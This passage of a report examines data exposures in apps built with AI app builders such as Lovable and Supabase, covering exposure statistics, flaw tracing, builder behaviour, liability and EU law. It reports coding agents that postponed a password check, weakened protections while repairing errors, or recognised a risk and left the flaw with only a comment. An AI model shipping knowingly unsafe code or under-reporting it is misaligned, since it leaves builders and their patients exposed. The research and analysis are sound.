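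The comparison with start-ups is even less settled, because two articles describe the start-ups differently. Modern Pentest, a company that sells simulated attacks, checked 107 start-ups from Y Combinator, an American investment programme, and found that 28% exposed personal data. Clubic says these start-ups were built with Lovable, but Infobae, which takes the figure from UpGuard's report, does not mention Lovable. Both articles call Matt Palmer "Matt Turner", so they probably paraphrase the same text, and one of them has changed its meaning.

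The 28% figure supports opposite conclusions depending on who built the start-ups' apps. If they were built with Lovable, 28% is a high rate for an app builder. If professional programmers did most of the work, the figure suggests that professionals do no better than app builders, and perhaps much worse, since only 3.6% of the apps in Symbiotic Security's sample had readable tables. Chance alone cannot explain that gap, because the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points for the 28%, which comes from 107 companies, and about 1 point for the 3.6%. But Modern Pentest counted exposed personal data while Symbiotic Security counted readable tables, and one may have searched much more thoroughly than the other.

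The same problem prevents a direct comparison between UpGuard's 5.4% for Supabase sites in general and Crissy Field's 21.4% for Lovable sites on Supabase. UpGuard tried one table name and counted any readable table, while Crissy Field looked through many tables and counted email addresses. UpGuard's sample also includes Lovable sites. The second figure is about four times the first, but until somebody runs one test on both groups, the true ratio could be anything from well above four to below one.

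The evidence does not show whether AI generation raises the rate of exposure. It better supports a rise in the total number of exposed apps. App builders let people publish millions of apps that they could not have written before, so even if the share exposed is as small as in other software, there would be many more exposed apps.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair control group would differ from the AI-made apps only in how people made them. Both groups should use the same database host, since an app whose server fetches all the data cannot fail in the same way. The apps should also be similar in age, popularity and purpose. A booking app stores more data that could leak than a restaurant menu does, so a sample with more booking apps will look worse regardless of who wrote the code.

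The researchers would also have to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the user's programming ability. Most articles mix the two by comparing non-programmers on Lovable with professional programmers who write code by hand. The researchers could isolate the tool's effect by comparing programmers who use Lovable with programmers who don't, and the effect of being able to read the code by comparing programmers and non-programmers who both use Lovable.

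The test has to be identical for AI-made apps and other software, and it should include requests from a second signed-in user. The person who decides whether the data in a readable table should be private should not know which group the app belongs to. Otherwise, a reviewer who expects AI-made apps to be insecure may count a contact list as a leak in an AI-made app but accept a similar list in other software as a public directory.

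Researchers would need about 435 apps in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% rate and a 10% rate at the usual standard of statistical significance. That is far fewer than UpGuard or Crissy Field examined, and few enough to check each app by hand.

A control group of apps written entirely by hand may be harder to find than to test, because such apps are becoming scarce now that AI is involved in most new Supabase databases. Apps from before 2023 would be easier to find, but their owners have had years to repair them, and some of the worst may have gone offline. Researchers could instead commission apps by giving the same description of a clinic's booking system to non-programmers with an app builder, programmers with the same app builder, and programmers working by hand. They would then test each app on the day its maker declared it finished.

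Such an experiment would show whether Lovable's apps are more or less safe than a programmer's. But the physiotherapist probably wouldn't have hired a programmer. Without Lovable, the clinic might have subscribed to a ready-made booking service or kept a paper diary, so a study of how app builders have affected patients' privacy would have to compare the app with those. A booking service has staff who maintain the access rules for all its clinics, but a single mistake by them can expose every clinic.

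## Tracing an exposure back to the generated code

Counts of exposed apps show that a table is open but not how it came to be open. Suppose a scan on 1 July finds that anyone can read the clinic's 1,000 bookings. Several histories could have led to this:

- The platform never wrote a policy for the table.
- The platform wrote a good policy, but another fault left the appointment list empty. When the physiotherapist complained, the platform added a `using ( true )` policy.
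- The physiotherapist asked for a page showing which times were taken, and the platform opened the whole table to provide it.
- Someone switched off row-level security (RLS) in Supabase's dashboard while looking for the cause of an error, and forgot to switch it back on.

A stranger gets 1,000 rows in all four cases, but each case needs a different remedy. A safer default would prevent the first. In the second, the platform needs to change how it repairs errors. In the third, it needs to ask the physiotherapist before opening access to anything. In the fourth, the generated code was correct, so a better model would not have prevented the exposure.

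### What a trace needs

An investigator needs five records to tell these histories apart:

| Record | Who holds it | What a scan from outside shows |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The builder has the typed messages, and the platform has everything sent with them | Nothing |
| The model and its version | The platform | Nothing |
| The change that introduced the fault | The platform, and the builder if the project's history is available | Nothing |
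| Later edits | The platform for changes to the code, the database host for changes made in its dashboard | Nothing |
| The settings at launch | The platform and the database host, if they kept them | Only what the settings allow on the day of the scan |

*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who build software by prompting, describes tools that send the model extra files, program output and standing instructions without showing them to the user. A builder using such a tool could save every message they typed and still not know everything the model received.

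The platform holds most of the records but may not have all of them. If the physiotherapist changed a policy in Supabase's dashboard, Lovable's code history may not include the change. Postgres stores only the current policies, so an investigator has to find older ones in saved files or logs.

An outside scan can reveal almost none of this, except perhaps which platform made the page. Strangers normally can't read the prompts either, although Lovable accidentally made the conversations in its public projects readable again in early 2026.

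### Reading the history of public code

Many programmers keep their code in public repositories, which store each change as a "commit" with a date, a description and the lines that changed. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, a study by Junquan Deng, Zhiyu Fan and Ruijie Meng, used these commits to trace flaws in launched apps to their causes. The revised version of the study has different counts and a larger experiment than the first.

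Repositories carry no label for apps made by prompting, so the researchers had to identify them. The first version describes three steps:

1. They searched GitHub for files and tags left by two AI tools, Lovable and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. (A coding agent is an AI model that can write files and run commands by itself.) This gave 74,800 candidates.
2. They kept projects that looked like real apps, with a written introduction, 500 to 1 million lines of code and 10 to 5,000 commits. That left 37,962.
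3. They kept projects in which AI had written the first commit, more than 85% of all commits and more than 85% of the lines. That left 10,517, and the revised version has 9,041.

Some commits carry an explicit marker, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, though the line quoted in the study doesn't give the model's version. The researchers recognised others by their style, such as emojis at the start of the description. Style is weaker evidence, since people can write that way too.

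The markers made the tracing possible, but they also limit the sample to projects with published code. The physiotherapist's project would not be included, because new Lovable projects are private by default. Someone who keeps a documented project on GitHub probably knows more about programming than the physiotherapist does.

The researchers then drew 200 launched web apps at random and audited their code. In the first version, four automated audits of each app, using two AI agents with two sets of security instructions, produced 9,353 reports. Merging duplicates and dropping reports nobody could act on left 1,934. Another agent then checked whether each remaining flaw was exploitable, partly by sending harmless test requests to the live app, which left 1,513.

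Finally, two researchers read the code for each flaw, examined the live site and counted the flaw only if both judged it exploitable. They rejected just 42 of the 1,513. Either the agent's check was very accurate or its reports influenced the researchers, and the study didn't test which.

The revised version reports 1,186 flaws, with at least one in 91% of the 200 apps. Like Symbiotic Security's 98%, this share includes apps with a single minor flaw, but the reviewers rated 76.7% of the flaws in the first version as high or critical.

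The first version also compares its results with OWASP's figures for software in general. Faulty access control affected 75.5% of the audited apps and 3.74% of the apps in OWASP's data. But four AI auditors reviewed the code of every app in the study, and nobody audited OWASP's apps the same way, so the comparison is weak evidence that AI made the apps less secure.

### Eight ways a flaw got in

For each flaw, two researchers read the faulty code, the commits that produced it and any comments nearby. They wrote down why the flaw had arisen, then merged similar reasons into eight "failure modes". The shares below are from the first version, which had 1,471 flaws:

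| Failure mode | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that safe code needs but the request did not mention | 43.9% |
| Demo-oriented design | The design includes a stopgap good enough only for a demonstration, such as storing login tokens in an encoding anyone can reverse | 16.1% |
| Function-fix side effects | A repair weakens a protection, such as a fixed email address and password added because Supabase's sign-in was failing | 14.5% |
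| Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers some parts of the code but not others that need it | 12.6% |
| Forgotten obligations | The code contains a note to finish a protection later, and nobody does | 6.9% |
| User-dependent security | Safety depends on a step left to the builder, such as keeping database backups out of a public repository | 4.6% |
| Insecure instructions | The builder's written instructions ask for something unsafe | 0.7% |
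| Hallucination | The code relies on something that does not exist, such as an invented encryption function | 0.6% |

The revised version's 55.5% for hidden security rules leaves 44.5% for the other seven modes together.

These shares depend on what each repository preserves. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they could identify insecure instructions only where the project's files or comments still contained them, so 0.7% is probably too low. The same problem may affect other modes. If the physiotherapist complained about an empty appointment list in Lovable's chat, the repository might show only the loose policy. A reviewer could reasonably attribute the flaw to a hidden security rule, although it was a side effect of a repair. The 55.5% may therefore include flaws whose cause was recorded only in a conversation the researchers couldn't read.

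### A login that never checked the password

The login without a password check, mentioned earlier, shows how much a trace can add. It belongs to an app called BoxCostPro, and its code works as follows:

1. The sign-in endpoint receives an email address and a password.
2. It looks up the user with that email address.
3. A comment marked "TODO" says to add the password check once the table of users has a password field. It continues, "For now, just log them in."
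4. The code logs in whoever has that email address, without using the password.

Anyone who knows a customer's email address can sign in as that customer. A tester who tried a wrong password would discover that the app accepts it, but not why.

According to the comment, the database had nowhere to store a password when the agent wrote the login, so the agent postponed the check. The requirement was already written in the code, so teaching the model that logins need passwords would not have helped. A person or program needed to look for unfinished security work before the launch. In the first version, the study found 102 forgotten obligations of this kind and rated 89.2% of them high or critical.

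The code still doesn't show what the builder and the agent said to each other. The builder may never have heard about the missing check, or may have been told and launched anyway. The builder may even have asked for a quick login without passwords, in which case an unsafe instruction was part of the cause. Only the conversation could show which of these happened.

### Why the audit blames so few database settings

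The audit attributes very few access-control flaws to database settings, although scans from outside mostly find open database tables. It assigns each flaw to the code that runs in the browser, the code that runs on the server, or "configuration". Only one of 339 access-control flaws is under configuration in the revised version, and only six of 530 were in the first version.

The study never defines configuration, which could explain much of the discrepancy. A Supabase policy is a few lines of SQL, which a platform can save in a file with the rest of the code. A reviewer might well call that file server code and so count a missing policy as a server flaw.

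The apps also differ, because the researchers searched for projects made with Claude Code as well as Lovable. Claude Code can build an app with its own server, which checks access in ordinary program code, and the app may have no Supabase tables that a browser can reach.

Each method also misses faults that the other can find. A scan with the public key rarely gets past a login, so it will usually miss a server function that lets one user open another's invoice. Someone reading the repository can find that function, but may not learn that the owner switched off row-level security (RLS) in a dashboard. The reviewers looked at the live apps too, but mainly to confirm flaws they already suspected from reading the code.

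The one-in-339 figure is therefore poor evidence that database rules are rarely at fault. The researchers could settle this by recounting the flaws with a separate category for database access rules, wherever the project stores them.

### Replaying the request that went wrong

A commit shows that a request once produced a flaw, but not whether it would do so again. Deng and colleagues tested this for 70 of the flaws by restoring each project to its state before the flaw, asking an agent for the same feature, and checking whether the same or a similar flaw came back. They wrote the requests themselves, so the test covers the kind of request that led to the flaw, not the builder's exact words.

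The baseline was a plain request like one a non-expert might write. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing: one added a security skill (a file of security instructions for the agent), two used a weaker or a stronger model, and four reworded the request. The experiment replayed each flaw three times in each set-up, for a total of 1,680 runs. The first version had replayed only 15 flaws, in 360 runs.

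| Set-up | Flaw came back, first version | Flaw came back, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 13% | 11.0% |
| Security skill | 22% | 11.9% |
| Detailed technical request | 56% | 45.7% |
| Strongest model | 33% | No gain over the baseline |

In the revised version, the flaw came back in 25.7% of the baseline runs. Many flaws are therefore partly a matter of chance, and a second attempt at the same request often avoids them. This figure is not the risk for an ordinary request, because the researchers replayed only requests that had already produced a flaw once.

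Asking for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half, and the security skill did about as well. The flaw still appeared in 11.0% of runs with one approach and 11.9% with the other, a difference of only two runs out of 210. The agent evidently could write safer code in many of these cases but did not do so unless prompted.

The result for detailed technical requests is more surprising, since clear specifications are standard advice. Deng and colleagues think the detail led the agent to follow the text literally and pay less attention to security. Or the requests may have included part of the faulty design. For example, an agent told to save a login token in a particular column may save it there unencrypted. Testing equally detailed requests that describe a safe design could distinguish between the two explanations.

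A stronger model gave no overall gain, and the first version suggests why. There, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, reduced flaws caused by missing knowledge from nine of 15 runs to two. But flaws caused by prioritizing quick results, such as demo-oriented designs and careless repairs, rose from six of 15 to ten. These numbers are small, and newer models may behave differently. One flaw, storing a login token for an outside service as plain text, recurred in 17 of 24 runs, including all three with Opus. Only the request for production-ready code reliably prevented it.

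In 90 of 434 faulty runs (21%) in the revised version, the agent recognised the risk but left the flaw in the code. In the first version, agents in this position often wrote a warning in a comment or recommended a fix instead of making it. A programmer might read the comment and act on it, but the physiotherapist doesn't read the code. In these runs, the agent's output contained evidence of the flaw on the day it wrote the code, and a platform could have searched for it then.

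### What the builder's acceptance records

When the physiotherapist publishes the booking app, the platform has a record of the request, the code and the builder's decision to keep it. That decision shows that the app seemed to work. Its value as evidence about security depends on how builders decide what to keep.

Chou and colleagues analysed 20 YouTube videos about building software by prompting an AI, including seven recorded working sessions with 254 prompts in total. Five of the seven people accepted every change the AI made, and the other two rejected six changes between them. Three of the seven never read any code.

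One of those three, who was not a professional programmer, worked for nearly five hours without opening a file. Of this person's 79 prompts, 43 contained a pasted error message, including 31 in a row, over about an hour, that contained nothing else. Pasting error messages can eventually fix a page that crashes, but an open table produces no error message.

Seven people on YouTube are a small and unusual sample, and some were performing for their viewers. One said they would accept everything without reading it because that was what vibe coding meant. Five of the seven were professional programmers, so the videos don't show that only beginners work this way.

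A larger survey, *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), does find a difference by experience. It questioned 162 people who build by prompting, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of AI-written code and knew that it can look correct when it isn't. But about 45% of the professionals said they always check it before use, and the only people who reported never checking it were non-developers. The non-developers also reported more confusion when something went wrong. The habits are self-reported, and most respondents used ChatGPT, not an app builder.

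People who worry about security may not mention it while they work. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of the 14 participants said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. But none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompts during the coding sessions, so a platform searching those prompts for signs of concern would have found none. Only two participants noticed a security problem that the task had not pointed out.

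### Confidence is no substitute

Research from before the AI app builders suggests that builders would give unreliable answers if a platform asked whether they think their app is secure. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks. Of these, 33 could use an AI assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, and the other 14 worked without it.

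The people with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks, but on average they rated their answers as more secure on all five. In a task that involved adding a row to a database, 36% of them left the code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the people without the assistant. One participant submitted an insecure function for signing messages after it passed tests they had written, which checked only whether the function worked.

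The study was small, and the overall effect on security narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds. Codex is also long outdated. A later experiment, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), gave 44 professional developers two tasks, one with GitHub's assistant Copilot and one without. None of them produced a fully secure solution to either task, but most were confident that they had. In the harder task, only seven of the 44 recognised that their code was insecure.

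Copilot had no significant effect on this confidence, so the experiment does not support the earlier finding that AI assistance makes people more overconfident. It does suggest that professionals misjudge security with or without AI. The physiotherapist can't read the code at all and so has even less basis for judging its security.

### The feedback that does not arrive

Suppose 100 clinics ask a platform for a booking app. The platform writes correct policies for 70 of them, policies that are too strict for 10, and policies that are too loose for 20. The 10 clinics with strict policies see an empty list and complain, while the other 90 publish their apps. If acceptance counts as success, the platform records 90 successes, including 20 exposed apps.

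Researchers later find two of the 20. Even if someone corrects both entries, the record still lists 18 exposed apps as successes. A model trained on this record would learn to avoid strict policies because they lead to complaints, but would learn little about avoiding loose ones.

These numbers are invented, and it is not publicly known how far any platform trains models on its customers' acceptances. But no platform or model developer has published evidence that an exposure found after launch is added to the record of the generation that caused it, or used in the model's training. Developers can also train models on security tests written in advance, but these check only for mistakes their writers thought of.

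The link between an exposure and the generated code is missing partly for organisational reasons. A researcher reports an app's address and an open endpoint to the builder or to a security team. To use the report as feedback, someone has to find the project, identify the change that opened the endpoint and mark that generation as faulty. Palmer's 2025 scan listed 170 projects. Lovable could in principle have looked these up in its own records, but nothing published shows whether it did.

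Even with complete records, it can be hard to say which generation was at fault. In the first version of *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, 65.1% of the projects had at least 25 commits, and the median time from first commit to last was under ten days. A flaw may also need two changes to appear. Suppose the platform creates a calendar view in March that ignores the policies but shows only which times are taken. This is harmless until May, when the physiotherapist asks for patients' names and the platform adds them to the view. The risky choice was made in March but exposed no one's data until May, so marking either change alone as faulty would be misleading.

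### Learning from patterns instead

A platform may not need to trace each exposure. If thousands of apps have open tables, the platform can make new tables private by default without knowing how any particular one was opened. Supabase took this approach when it removed the broad grants on new tables. Lovable did too when it changed its model's standing instructions in response to faults Wiz had seen across many apps.

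*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) shows how much a general measure can achieve. Andročec wrote descriptions of 100 web apps and had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, build each one twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements in the request and once without it. The paragraph was the same for every app.

Across the 400 apps, the paragraph reduced security scanner findings by about a third, from roughly 20 per app to between 13 and 14. It worked about equally well with both agents. High-severity findings in the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54.

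The paragraph also had the side effect of roughly doubling the number of outside software packages each app named, because the agents added packages to meet the requirements. High-severity warnings about such packages rose from 198 to 344. Warnings per package did not rise, so the increase came from using more packages. Some of the additions were unnecessary, since the agents often added login software to apps that had no users.

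The experiment is less informative about the exposures that researchers find in launched apps. Most of the reduction was in problems that a scanner can detect without attacking the app, such as missing security headers and weak cookie settings. The paragraph included an instruction for the agents to limit users to their own data, but the scanners did not sign in as one user and request another's data, so the access rules may have improved by much more than a third or hardly at all.

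General instructions also seem to work better on simple problems. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, the researchers reopened 38 of the developers' chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated encryption standard. In the harder task, which involved access to a user's account at another service, it neither corrected nor mentioned several common mistakes.

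Deng and colleagues needed traced flaws to set up their replay, but anyone can now ask for production-ready code without tracing anything. A few hundred well-traced flaws may be enough to choose general fixes for millions of apps, provided those flaws resemble the ones in private projects. Flaws from public repositories may not, because the owners of public repositories probably know more about programming than the owners of private projects. A platform could check this by tracing the flaws in a random sample of its own exposed apps, with the builders' permission.

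The sample would also help the platform choose the right fix, because a count of open tables doesn't show how they became open. If most never had a policy, private defaults would prevent many of them. If most became open when the platform repaired an empty page, private defaults could make things worse, because more pages would start out empty and more builders would ask for repairs.

To find out whether a fix works in launched apps, a platform also needs some link between each app and the generation that produced its code. Suppose the platform changes its standing instructions on 1 June. It could test 1,000 apps made in May and 1,000 made in June, each 30 days after launch, and compare the share of each group that has open tables. Testing every app at the same age matters because older apps have had more time to acquire faults through later edits. The platform can run these tests itself,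 without waiting for a researcher to find the exposed apps.

This comparison needs only the date the code was generated, the versions of the model and the standing instructions, and the test result. The platform can leave out the conversations, where builders may have pasted keys or patients' names.

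## Deciding who must fix it and tell the people affected

A platform that tests the apps made with it will find open tables, and someone then has to close them and tell the people whose data was open. In the clinic's case, that person or company could be the physiotherapist, Lovable or Supabase. All three had a part in the bookings table, but both companies' terms leave much of the work to the customer.

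### The case for holding the builder responsible

Lovable, Replit and Wix, which owns Base44, all placed responsibility on their customers in May 2026, after Red Access found private data in apps made on such platforms. Futurism quotes a Lovable spokesperson as telling WIRED that the company supplies security tools and that an app's configuration is "ultimately the creator's responsibility". Wix told WIRED that the exposures came from the settings users chose, not from a fault in its platform. A Wix spokesperson told Axios that an app anyone can open, like a public webpage, is not a breach.

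Replit's table of duties makes the company responsible for generating the code. The customer is responsible for reviewing the code, controlling who can see what in the published app, testing the app's security, handling researchers' reports and complying with privacy law. Replit argues that only the customer knows what "fixed" means for a particular app.

That is a good argument for some faults, since only the clinic can decide whether the receptionist may read treatment notes. It doesn't work well for code review. Replit advises customers to read the code its AI agent writes, especially the parts that handle sign-in and data, but the physiotherapist can't do that.

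### Replit's change of position

A year earlier, when the exposed apps were made with Lovable, Replit's chief executive, Masad, had argued the opposite. "We can't expect novice developers to audit low-level security configs," he told Albergotti, adding that a tool that makes publishing easy should make accidental exposure hard. Palmer, also of Replit, called for secure defaults and objected to platforms shifting the whole burden to users or blaming them. Lovable accepted part of the criticism, writing on X that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security".

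Red Access's 2026 findings included apps made with Replit. Masad responded that owners could make their apps private with one click, and complained that Red Access had given Replit only 24 hours before going to the press.

Masad's two statements are partly compatible, because a novice can understand a switch marked "public" and "private" but not a database policy. However, Replit's table of duties also makes customers responsible for checking the security of generated code, which is close to the audit that Masad had said novices couldn't be expected to do.

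Dor Zvi, Red Access's chief executive, doubts that anyone can teach the whole world about security. Zvi, whose mother builds apps with Lovable, does not expect her to think about which role should have access to what.

Online services have traditionally been liable for their own security, while the makers of the tools used to build them have not. Albergotti thinks AI app builders belong in a new category, and that these platforms should keep apps in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage an app can do. Anyone who takes an app out of the sandbox to run a business would then be responsible for the consequences. This would make liability clearer, but sandboxed apps could do less, and the clinic's app might need to leave the sandbox as soon as it took payments.

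### Supabase's shared responsibility

The *Shared Responsibility Model* published by Supabase, the database host, makes customers responsible for access to their tables, while Supabase provides the controls and sends security alerts. Supabase says it could prevent more mistakes, but customers would eventually find the restrictions prohibitive. It also advises against giving an inexperienced team member access to the live database. The clinic can't follow this advice, because the physiotherapist is inexperienced and there is no one else to do the work.

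The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) gives small businesses similar advice about cloud services in general. They can expect the provider to meet its responsibilities, but they need to understand their own and how to meet them. Dividing responsibility this way works if the customer understands their share or pays someone who does.

Supabase has since taken on more of the work itself. Since 30 May 2026, new projects have no longer had broad grants on new tables by default. Supabase explained that when it launched, a human reviewed each database change and switched on row-level security (RLS), a model it concluded "doesn't scale". Customers are still responsible for access, but forgetting a step is now more likely to produce an error than to leave a table open.

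The word "customer" can also be ambiguous. If the clinic has its own Supabase account, it is Supabase's customer. If it uses Lovable Cloud, Lovable's own hosting service, Lovable provides the database and Supabase is Lovable's supplier. Supabase then leaves Lovable to control access to the data, and Lovable leaves that to the physiotherapist, who may never have heard of Supabase.

### Lovable's assurances and its terms

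Albergotti reports that in an April 2025 thread, Lovable called its sites "pretty much guaranteed to be secure" and promised to help keep an app secure "even if you don't know anything about security". The thread did warn that a badly configured Supabase database can expose data.

Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2025), last updated that February, offered much less. Lovable accepted no liability for security vulnerabilities in AI-generated code or for "unintended data exposure in generated code". Customers agreed to cover Lovable's costs if someone brought a claim over an app the customer had made. Under another clause, nothing Lovable told customers outside the terms, presumably including in posts on X, could create a warranty.

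The terms also capped Lovable's total liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the clinic paid $25 a month, it could recover at most $300, and on the free plan it could recover nothing. The law may override such limits in some places, as stated in the terms.

Later versions state the customer's duties more directly. The October 2025 version makes customers "solely responsible" for reviewing and validating AI output, a sentence missing from the February version. It also prohibits sensitive data, including health information covered by the US privacy law HIPAA. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) keep both rules but allow sensitive data if the customer's plan or a separate agreement permits it.

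A clinic that stores treatment notes could therefore break the terms by using the app as intended. If Lovable doesn't want such data on its standard plans, the most useful time to tell the physiotherapist is when they ask for a patient record in their prompt.

These terms bind Lovable and its customers. The patients never agreed to them, so the terms can determine who pays whom after a leak, but not what anyone owes the patients.

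### The dispute over CVE-2025-48757

The same disagreement appears in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Its record of the fault Palmer reported describes an insufficient row-level security policy "in Lovable through 2025-04-15" that lets strangers read or write to the databases of generated sites. The fault has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical.

An early copy of the entry on Palmer's finding, from 30 May 2025, has no mention of a dispute. By 21 August the entry had a "disputed" tag and a note giving Lovable's reason, that "each individual customer of the Lovable platform accepts a responsibility" for protecting their app's data. This objection is about who is responsible, and the note records no denial that the databases were open.

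MITRE, the American nonprofit that issued the entry, kept it and recorded the objection. The tag shows that the supplier disagrees, but it is not a ruling on who is right.

The catalogue works best for a product with numbered versions. If version 4.1 of a program has a flaw and 4.2 fixes it, users look up their version and update. CVE-2025-48757 departs from this in several ways:

- **The version is a date.** The record lists Lovable as affected up to 15 April 2025. An app made on 10 April with correct policies is safe, while one made in May with a loose policy is exposed.
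- **There is no update to install.** Palmer's technical entry gives the affected versions as "all" and the fixed versions as "none". Lovable can improve the code it generates from now on, but the clinic's policies stay as they are until someone changes them.
- **One score covers very different apps.** An open table of patients' bookings may deserve a 9.3. An app that exposes only a restaurant's menu has lost nothing confidential, and an app with correct policies does not have the flaw at all.
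- **Exploitation is hard to define.** EPSS, a system that forecasts attacks on catalogued flaws, put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at 0.8% in October 2026. For a fault spread over thousands of databases, it is unclear whether theft from a single clinic would count.

Even the score depends partly on where one draws the line between Lovable and its customers' apps. In the scoring system, scope changes when a flaw in one component lets an attacker affect something under separate control. The record lists the scope as changed, which fits the view that the flaw is in Lovable and the damage is in a customer's database. Palmer's technical entry lists it as unchanged. Making only that change to the record lowers the score from 9.3 ("critical") to 8.2 ("high").

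The entry makes more sense if the generator is considered the faulty product. Lovable is one product from one supplier, and Lovable can fix its tendency to omit policies or write loose ones. The entry also gave researchers and national security agencies a name for the problem. It is much less useful to the physiotherapist, who needs to know whether one particular table is open.

### Who could know, act and give notice

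The general arguments are easier to judge against particular faults. For each one it helps to ask who could have known about it, who could have changed it and who can reach the people affected:

| Fault | Who could have known | Who could have changed it | Who can reach those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bookings table has no row-level security | Lovable and Supabase, with an automatic check | Lovable before launch, the clinic at any time | The clinic |
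| The page contains the secret key to a paid AI service | Lovable, by searching the code before publication | Lovable can remove the key from the page, but the clinic or the AI service has to revoke it | The clinic, which is itself the main victim |
| The platform fails to enforce its own privacy setting | The platform | The platform | The platform can reach builders, who can reach their users |

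The clinic, as the builder, is the party least able to notice the missing policy, so Lovable should prevent or detect it. The clinic should tell the patients, because it is best able to do so. Warning the builder before publication does not fully meet Lovable's responsibility if the builder can't understand the warning. According to TechRadar, Lovable held in early 2026 that acting on its scan's recommendations is up to the developer. That is reasonable if the warning reads "anyone can read your patients' names", but much less so if it reads "RLS disabled in public".

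The physiotherapist bears more of the responsibility if the table has a policy that is wrong for this clinic, such as one that lets all patients see the calendar. Lovable can't detect that error unless the physiotherapist describes the right policy.

Responsibility for the leaked key depends on who put it in the page. If Lovable's model wrote it there, Lovable made the mistake. If the physiotherapist pasted it into a text box meant for public content, Lovable is at most partly responsible. Either way, the clinic has to revoke the key, because the account with the AI service is in its name. If the key gives access to the database, the clinic also has to consider whether to tell its patients.

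Builders are responsible for configuring their apps, but that doesn't make them responsible for flaws in the platform itself. Strangers could register for apps on Base44 even though the customers who built them had chosen the strictest privacy setting. When Lovable's public projects became readable in 2026, the company first attributed this to the projects' settings and unclear documentation, though some of the builders had once had no private setting to choose. It later acknowledged that its communication had been inadequate, according to Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach*.

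Platforms can contact builders only if they know which apps are exposed, so it was fair for Lovable and Wix to complain in May that Red Access had not given them its list of web addresses. Lovable also wanted researchers to be able to report findings directly to app owners. But both companies host the apps and could look for exposed ones themselves.

### Duties under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The clinic decides to collect patients' bookings, so it is the controller. Lovable's *Data Processing Agreement* (2025) names the customer as controller and Lovable as processor. If the clinic has its own Supabase account, Supabase is also a processor for the clinic.

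These roles determine who must tell whom after a breach:

1. A processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay.
2. The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk.
3. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay.

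In the earlier example, a researcher wrote to the clinic on 3 July, and the clinic closed the table on 20 July and told its patients on 1 August. If the letter was enough to make the clinic aware of a breach, the 72 hours ended on 6 July, two weeks before the repair. The clinic should not have waited until it understood everything, because the GDPR allows a controller to supply the details in stages.

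Under the GDPR, a breach requires a security failure that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure or access, so an open table is not automatically a breach. A researcher who reads patients' rows has had unauthorised access, though the risk is lower if the researcher deletes any copies. Without logs, the clinic cannot show that nobody else read them. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so it probably wouldn't cover a couple's holiday planner.

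Lovable's contract limits what the clinic can expect from the company. It defines a breach as a confirmed breach of "Lovable's security", and an overly permissive policy in a customer's database may not qualify. If the customer caused the breach, Lovable will share what it had learned by the time it identified the cause, and may charge for further help. The contract also makes customers responsible for "certain configurations and design decisions" without listing them. If Lovable's model wrote the policy and the physiotherapist never saw it, the company and the physiotherapist could each plausibly claim that the other made the decision.

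In an undated version of its *Data Processing Agreement*, Lovable promises notice within 72 hours of "confirming" a breach, which can be long after the first report. In the 2026 incident, the first report came on 22 February and the repair on 20 April. If Lovable had confirmed a breach on the day of the repair, it would have had until 23 April to give notice, 60 days after the first report. Under the GDPR, a processor's duty to notify begins when it becomes aware of a breach, and a regulator could ask whether Lovable was already aware when HackerOne received the report on its behalf.

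Roles under the GDPR depend on who actually makes the decisions, so a contract alone doesn't settle them. Lovable's 2026 terms allow it to train AI models on customers' data unless the customers object. If it used patients' data that way, it would be pursuing its own purpose, so it would probably be a controller for that use. Processors also have their own duty to keep data secure. Regulators and courts must decide how far that duty extends to a policy written by the processor's model, and none of the platforms' statements quoted here cites a ruling on it.

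### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies

The GDPR puts most duties on whoever uses the data and few on whoever made the software, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is aimed at the makers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must do the same for severe security incidents that affect the product.

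The Act covers "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software placed on the EU market, together with any remote processing they need to work. It does not cover websites and cloud services that are not part of such a product, so it probably excludes the clinic's booking site and any platform that people use only through a browser. If a platform also supplies a phone or desktop app, the Act may cover at least that app and the servers behind it. A builder who sold a phone app made by prompting could count as a manufacturer, with the same duties.

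Even if the Act covers a platform, most of the known exposures would not have triggered the duty to report an exploited vulnerability. That duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, and Palmer, Wiz and Red Access were researchers. The reporting duties are less than three months old, so courts have had little time to clarify how the Act applies to app builders. The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027 and include secure default settings, which Palmer asked Lovable for in 2025.

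## Repairing the app and catching the next fault before launch

The clinic's bookings stay exposed until someone repairs the app, whoever is responsible. The order of the steps matters because a step taken too early can be wasted or damage the evidence.

### The order of repair

Suppose the researcher's letter has just arrived and the clinic has its own Supabase account. The physiotherapist, or whoever helps, should proceed as follows:

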